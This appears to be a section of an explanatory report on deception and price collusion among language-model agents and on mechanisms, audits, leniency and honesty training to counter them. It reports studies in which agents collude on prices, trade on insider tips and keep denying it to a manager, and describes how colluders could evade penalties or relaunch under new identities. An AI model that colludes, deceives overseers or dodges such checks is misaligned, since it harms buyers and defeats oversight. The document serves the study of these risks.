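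Milkowski and Weninger had language models play Among Us, a game in which crew members complete tasks while impostors try to stop them. Their *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in earlier studies, models built for reasoning were often better at deceiving others than at detecting deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) moves the game into a three-dimensional world, where agents can mislead others through actions as well as words.

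Part of the advantage may come from liars being rare. Suppose two of seven players are impostors, and an agent suspects 70% of impostors and 30% of honest players. On average it suspects 1.4 impostors and 1.5 honest players, so slightly more than half its suspicions are wrong. Overseers looking for a few dishonest agents in a large group would have the same problem, and it would get worse as the proportion of liars fell.

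Hidden-role games give some players a reason to deceive from the start, so they are better evidence of how well models can deceive than of how often they would choose to. Competition for an audience is better evidence of that tendency, because nobody has to ask the models to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over customers, voters and social media users. They found that this training could make the models less aligned, even when they were explicitly told to stay truthful.

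To see how this could happen, suppose 10% of a model's sales pitches exaggerate, and an exaggerated pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. Pitches compete in random pairs, and the developer trains the model to produce each kind in proportion to its share of wins in the previous round. The share of exaggerated pitches rises to 11.8% after one round and passes half after twelve. Each developer has only rewarded success, and one that refused to would lose customers to the others. Customers could stop this by learning to discount exaggeration, but then they would discount honest pitches too, much as the shop ignored the supplier.

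## Rules that make honesty pay and collusion fail

The shop in the last section ignored its supplier's messages because the supplier earned a commission of 12 on every large order and would have claimed demand was high even when it was low. A rule can fix this by making the supplier pay 3 whenever its agent says demand will be high and it turns out low. When demand is low, talking the shop into a large order now earns the supplier 12 − 3 = 9, while telling the truth earns it 10. The shop can therefore believe the messages, and the supplier's average payoff rises from 6 to 14.8, so the supplier has good reason to ask for the rule.

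Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that deals with designing such rules. The designer starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would lead self-interested players to it, even though the players know things the designer doesn't.

The revelation principle narrows the search through the endless possible rules. If any set of rules produces an outcome in equilibrium, so does a simpler set under which players just report their private information and honest reporting is an equilibrium. Take an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, each does best in equilibrium by bidding half its value. The auctioneer could instead ask for the values and bid half of each on the bidder's behalf. A bidder with a value of 8 that claimed 6 would then bid 3 instead of 4. It could have bid 3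 in the original auction too, but 4 was its best bid there, so it gains nothing by lying.

By the revelation principle, a designer who wants to know whether any rules can achieve some result only has to examine rules that make honesty an equilibrium. But the principle assumes that players trust the designer to use their reports only as promised. Such an equilibrium also only rules out gains from lying alone, so a group of players may still gain by coordinating their lies.

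### An honest auction that helps colluders

In a second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three agents bid for an item worth 10, 8 and 3 to their principals. If all three bid honestly, the agent with a value of 10 wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

No agent can do better by lying, whatever the others bid, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins. If the agent with a value of 8 bid 11, it would win and pay 10 for something worth 8. If the agent with a value of 10 bid 7, it would lose the item and the gain of 2 it would have made. Agents therefore don't have to guess what their rivals will bid.

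Now suppose the top two agents collude and the one with a value of 8 bids 0. The winner pays 3 instead of 8, and the two can share the 5 that the seller loses. They don't need to trust each other, because the agent that stepped aside could win only by bidding more than 10, and it would then pay 10 for something it values at 8.

Collusion is much harder if the winner pays its own bid, because colluders then have a motive to betray each other, which they lack under the rule that makes honest bidding best. To pay only 3, the chosen winner must bid just over 3, and its partner can then outbid it and gain almost 5. The winner would have to pay the partner about 5 to stay out, which is everything the two gain by colluding. But agents in this auction no longer do best by bidding honestly. Each wants to bid less than its value and has to guess how much less.

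*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how governments fight collusion and how AI platforms might copy their methods. It cites the economist Paul Klemperer's argument that open auctions with rising bids are especially vulnerable to collusion, because bidders can signal to one another and immediately punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Competition authorities often recommend sealed bids for this reason. The example shows that sealed bids are not enough to prevent collusion if the winner pays the second-highest bid.

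The seller could also refuse to sell for less than 6, which would limit its loss to 2. But if nobody valued the item at more than 5, it would go unsold even though no one had colluded. Most remedies for collusion have a similar drawback. A good remedy has to keep working after agents adapt to it, and it should not prevent cooperation that harms nobody.

### Warnings, damages and a third seller

Garra tested three remedies in the market with two pricing agents described earlier, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. The agents again ran on DeepSeek-V3.1. Each remedy had seven runs of 300 rounds with the prompt that stressed profit and seven with the prompt that mentioned undercutting. The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds.

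| Remedy | Competitive price | Price with profit prompt | Runs above competitive price | Price with undercutting prompt | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.47 | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.47 | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.47 | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 2 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.39 | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The two-sentence warning in the prompt was that an antitrust regulator monitored the market and that sustained high prices might lead to penalties. No penalties followed, so an agent that kept experimenting could have learned that the warning was empty. The warning still removed more than half of the price increase under the profit prompt.

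The second remedy changes the agents' profits. Each round, a simulated regulator calculates each seller's overcharge, which is the amount by which its price exceeds 1.47, multiplied by its sales. The regulator adds 15% of the overcharge to a running total, 90% of which carries over to the next round. It then multiplies the total by a detection probability and subtracts the result from the seller's profit. The probability starts at 2% and rises if prices are climbing or have stayed well above the competitive level over the last 25 rounds.

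If both sellers settle at the monopoly price, each overcharges by about 16.5 a round, the running total levels off at about 24.7 and the detection probability is 66%. Each loses 16.3 of its 33.75 profit and keeps 17.4, less than the 22.3 it would earn by competing. The penalty grows with the overcharge because, in the 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington that inspired this remedy, fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel settles on.

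Garra's agents didn't know the formula and saw only their reduced profits. Their written plans contained no clear sign that they had noticed a regulator. Two agents that worked out the formula could hold their prices at about 1.65 and each keep roughly 26.9 a round after penalties, a fifth more than under competition. The remedy makes full monopoly pricing unprofitable, but agents can still profit from milder collusion.

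Catching these sellers with a harsher formula would risk punishing honest ones. If the cost of making each unit rose from 1 to 1.20, ordinary competition would produce a price of 1.65. A regulator still using the old benchmark would then take about a tenth of two innocent sellers' profits. Garra could calculate the competitive price exactly from the demand formula, but a real regulator would have to estimate it.

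The third remedy added a seller that picked a random price each round between about 1.43 and 1.52, close to the old competitive level. Because customers now had another product to choose from, the competitive price for the two original sellers fell to 1.39, and the price that would maximise their joint profit fell to 1.56. Colluding would now earn each of them only about 1.7 more per round than competing, compared with 11.5 before. Agents that adapt can't easily get around this remedy, because it leaves them little to gain from colluding.

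The newcomer also ignored price wars, so the others could neither threaten nor recruit it. A third language model might have joined them, as Keppo and colleagues' three patient agents did when they all settled at 2.00. Entry has also worked against human firms. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth company entered in 2012, and then all three launched low-cost brands. But a regulator can't create a seller by changing a prompt, and Garra points out that prices below the competitive level may reflect excessive pressure on the sellers.

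These results come from one model and few runs. The entrant's effect is too large to be luck, but the ranking of the other two remedies is uncertain. If the warning and the damages worked equally well, chance would still produce a gap as large as 6 of 7 runs against 3 of 7 about a quarter of the time. The table may also exaggerate every remedy's effect, because all seven baseline runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 16 of the 21 runs in Garra's full reproduction.

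### Telling agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues tried a more direct prompt on GPT-5-mini, telling the agents to avoid collusion but not how to avoid it. They ran each pairing five times.

| Sellers | Price without the instruction | Price with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| One sees its rival's prices, one doesn't | 2.09 | 1.44 |
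| Two myopic | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Prices fell much further than under Garra's warning, though the models and wording differed. In three of the four pairings, prices ended just above the cost of 1. At a price of 1.04, each seller earns about 2 a round, less than a tenth of what it would earn by competing normally. The agents seem to have stopped pursuing profit, although the instruction only required them to set prices independently.

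Shoppers would welcome this, but no firm would keep such an agent for long. Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add the instruction and that a regulator may be unable to verify it. If a firm lets software rewrite its prompts to raise profit, the rewriting would probably remove the instruction's effect, even if the firm didn't intend that.

### RealPage and the limits of hiding data

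A regulator can limit what agents know about their rivals instead of changing what the agents want. The best-known case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software helps landlords set rents. Renters and government lawyers alleged that landlords used the software, and the confidential data it gathered from them, to raise rents together.

In May 2026, a federal judge in North Carolina approved a settlement between RealPage and the US Department of Justice (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*, the company must stop using confidential, non-public information to help landlords set rents. It did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case continues.

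Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court in Tennessee approved settlements in October. When the plaintiffs' law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced the proposed terms in July, they said that the settling defendants denied all the allegations and that the court had not decided who was right. The settlements therefore show which remedy the government chose, but not how much the software raised rents or whether the remedy will lower them.

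The theory behind the remedy is sound, because sellers find it harder to keep prices high when they are less likely to notice undercutting. Keppo and colleagues regard their experiment as direct evidence for this, because prices fell when one of two agents could not see its rival's past prices.

That evidence applies only partly to the RealPage case, because the experiment hid prices from one seller, while the settlement restricts a service that many landlords share. If neither seller had seen the other's prices, neither could have used an information advantage to undercut the other, and the result might have been different.

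Agents could adapt by gathering rent data from public listings or by watching their own vacancies for signs that a rival has cut its price. Hiding data can also do harm. Keppo and colleagues point out that rental records show what tenants will pay as well as what competitors charge, and cite research in which limiting firms' data about consumers left them worse off.

### Training the agents instead

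A developer could also train agents to be less prone to collude in any market. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of GPT-4o on worked solutions to simple economic games. One version maximised its own payoff. The other also considered what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a moral question associated with the philosopher Immanuel Kant.

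In the standard form of this moral model, an agent maximises

(1 − κ) × its actual payoff + κ × its payoff if the other player copied it,

where κ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the moral question.

Lu and colleagues then put the agents in a pricing market with two sellers. Under a prompt that implicitly encouraged collusion, the original GPT-4o charged nearly the monopoly price. The self-interested version charged less and the moral version charged least, though still more than the competitive price. Under a prompt that stressed competition, the self-interested version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged well below it. The moral version's prices changed least between the two prompts.

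The self-interested result makes sense if GPT-4o's high prices came partly from a general habit of cooperating, which the training reduced. The moral result is more surprising. A seller that asks what price it would like both sellers to charge should choose the monopoly price, because that earns the two of them the most. The formula leads to low prices only if the agent also considers the buyers. Perhaps the agent learned a general concern for others from the training instead of the formula, and that concern helped shoppers here but might not elsewhere. A firm would also need a reason to choose an agent that earns less than its rival's.

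In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models for honesty and tested them on a simulated investment desk. An insider told either a lone agent or a team of three about a coming merger. In the team, one agent gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the decision and reported it. The agents could trade on the tip, which is illegal, and then had to explain the trade to a manager, who asked directly whether they had known about the merger. The study covered seven open models under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure.

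| Share of all runs | Lone agent | Team | Team after honesty training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 68% | 37% |
| Traded, hid the reason and kept denying it | 31% | 62% | 30% |

Onyame and colleagues conclude that agents deceive more when they work in a team. Most of the increase came from teams trading illegally more often. After an illegal trade, the rates of sustained denial were similar, at about 88% for lone agents and 91% for teams. The division of roles may explain part of the effect, since another agent had already factored the tip into the recommendation that the deciding agent received.

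The training examples taught models to disclose harmful instructions and admit earlier dishonesty. None involved insider trading, so it is encouraging that the training still helped there. But it worked mainly by preventing trades, and teams that still traded kept up the lie about 81% of the time.

In a more effective method, a stronger model writes its own answers, and a smaller model already trained for honesty calculates how likely it would have been to choose each word. Training then moves the stronger model's probabilities towards the smaller one's. With instructions to act ethically and a threat to the firm's survival, this cut the teams' rate of sustained denial from 80% to 3%. This result covers one of twenty combinations of instructions and pressure, and instructions to be ruthless would be a harder test.

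None of these agents went through further training for profit after learning to be honest. El and Zou's results on competition for customers suggest that such training could undo some of the benefit. An agent can also become too forthcoming and, for example, tell a buyer the lowest price its principal would accept, so researchers should check that honest agents can still keep legitimate secrets.

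### When reporting a partner pays

If agents collude anyway, somebody has to catch them. Suppose two agents each gain 10 by colluding, an audit catches them 20% of the time, and each then pays a fine of 30. The expected fine is 6, so colluding still earns each agent 4 on average.

To expose cartels, governments offer leniency to the first member that reports. The truck maker MAN, for example, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues, who describe this case, propose that AI platforms offer similar leniency to agents that hand over evidence, with smaller benefits for those that report later.

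The table gives agent A's payoff under such a rule. A report ends the collusion, so neither agent keeps its 10. If both report, each has an even chance of being first.

| A's choice | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 4 | −30 |
| Report, with immunity from the fine | 0 | −15 |
| Report, with immunity and a reward of 6 | 6 | −12 |

Idowu and colleagues write that leniency puts colluders in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each does best by reporting first. With these numbers, immunity alone doesn't create that dilemma, because if B stays silent, A gets 4 by staying silent and 0 by reporting. The game is closer to a stag hunt, in which silence is safe only between agents that trust each other. A should report if it thinks there is more than a 21% chance that B will. Adding a reward above 4 makes reporting the better choice whatever B does. US financial regulators already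 pay whistleblowers a share of the fines they collect, and Idowu and colleagues cite evidence that such payments bring in more good tips.

AI systems that are near-copies of each other might stay silent even when offered the reward for reporting. If each expects the other to choose as it does, it compares a payoff of 4 for mutual silence with −12 for mutual reporting and stays silent. Leniency, like most remedies that depend on distrust, is therefore more promising between agents that differ.

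Colluders could also punish informers, for example by each putting up a deposit that an informer would forfeit. Any deposit above 2 would cancel the advantage of the reward. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a way for agents to report anonymously. The informer signs its report with a ring signature, which proves that a member of some group signed it but not which one. It must report the plan before the group carries it out and put up a deposit of its own, which should discourage false reports. This can protect an informer in a large group, but when only two agents collude, the other knows who reported it.

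AI agents create another problem because they can easily get new identities. If two agents stage a fake cartel so that one can report the other for the reward, the pair gains 6 and loses 30, which leaves them worse off. But Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer can relaunch a punished agent with small changes at almost no cost. If the only penalty is a ban or a worse reputation for that agent, its owner could discard it, collect the reward and start again. Fining the owner would prevent this, though it might punish a firm for behaviour that nobody there intended.

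Audits also flag honest agents. Suppose a screening program flags 80% of colluding pairs and 5% of honest ones, and 2% of pairs collude. Among 1,000 pairs, it flags 16 that collude and 49 that don't. If a platform automatically fined every flagged agent 30, an honest agent would lose 1.5 on average. Agents would then avoid any harmless cooperation that looked suspicious and was worth less than 1.5 to them. In the human systems that Idowu and colleagues describe, a flag leads to a closer investigation before anyone is punished. This is slower, but it gives honest agents less reason to avoid one another.

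### Who should see what

The remedies conflict most over transparency. Buyers and auditors need information to recognise collusion, but colluders can use the same information to check that nobody is breaking their agreement. Idowu and colleagues note that price transparency helps fight corruption but can also help cartels survive. Duclaux and colleagues therefore treat what agents can learn about one another as something a designer should choose. Two states trying to avoid an arms race would choose more openness than a company whose agents check one another.

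One proposal is to restrict information that is useful to sellers but not to buyers. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling future price rises through public announcements, and made them stop publishing non-binding intentions. Customers lost little, since they could not hold a company to such an announcement.

Rules can also limit information to the people who need it. An outside monitor could read every agent's messages and prices without passing them on to the other agents, much as independent observers sit in on bid evaluations for some construction projects. This avoids helping colluders, but the public has to trust the monitor. Officials who work closely with an industry for years may come to share its point of view, so some agencies rotate their staff.

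Publishing prices after a delay is a compromise. If sellers learn of undercutting only after 12 rounds, they need a discount factor of about 0.93 to sustain the monopoly price, compared with 0.39 if they learn of it after one. Researchers and courts could still use the old figures to look for collusion, but shoppers couldn't use them to compare current prices. A seller might also detect undercutting from a drop in its own sales long before the figures appeared.

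Publishing averages works better in large markets. When one of 20 sellers cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66, the average falls by 0.013, which the others could easily mistake for noise. In a market with two sellers, each can work out exactly what the other charged by doubling the average and subtracting its own price.
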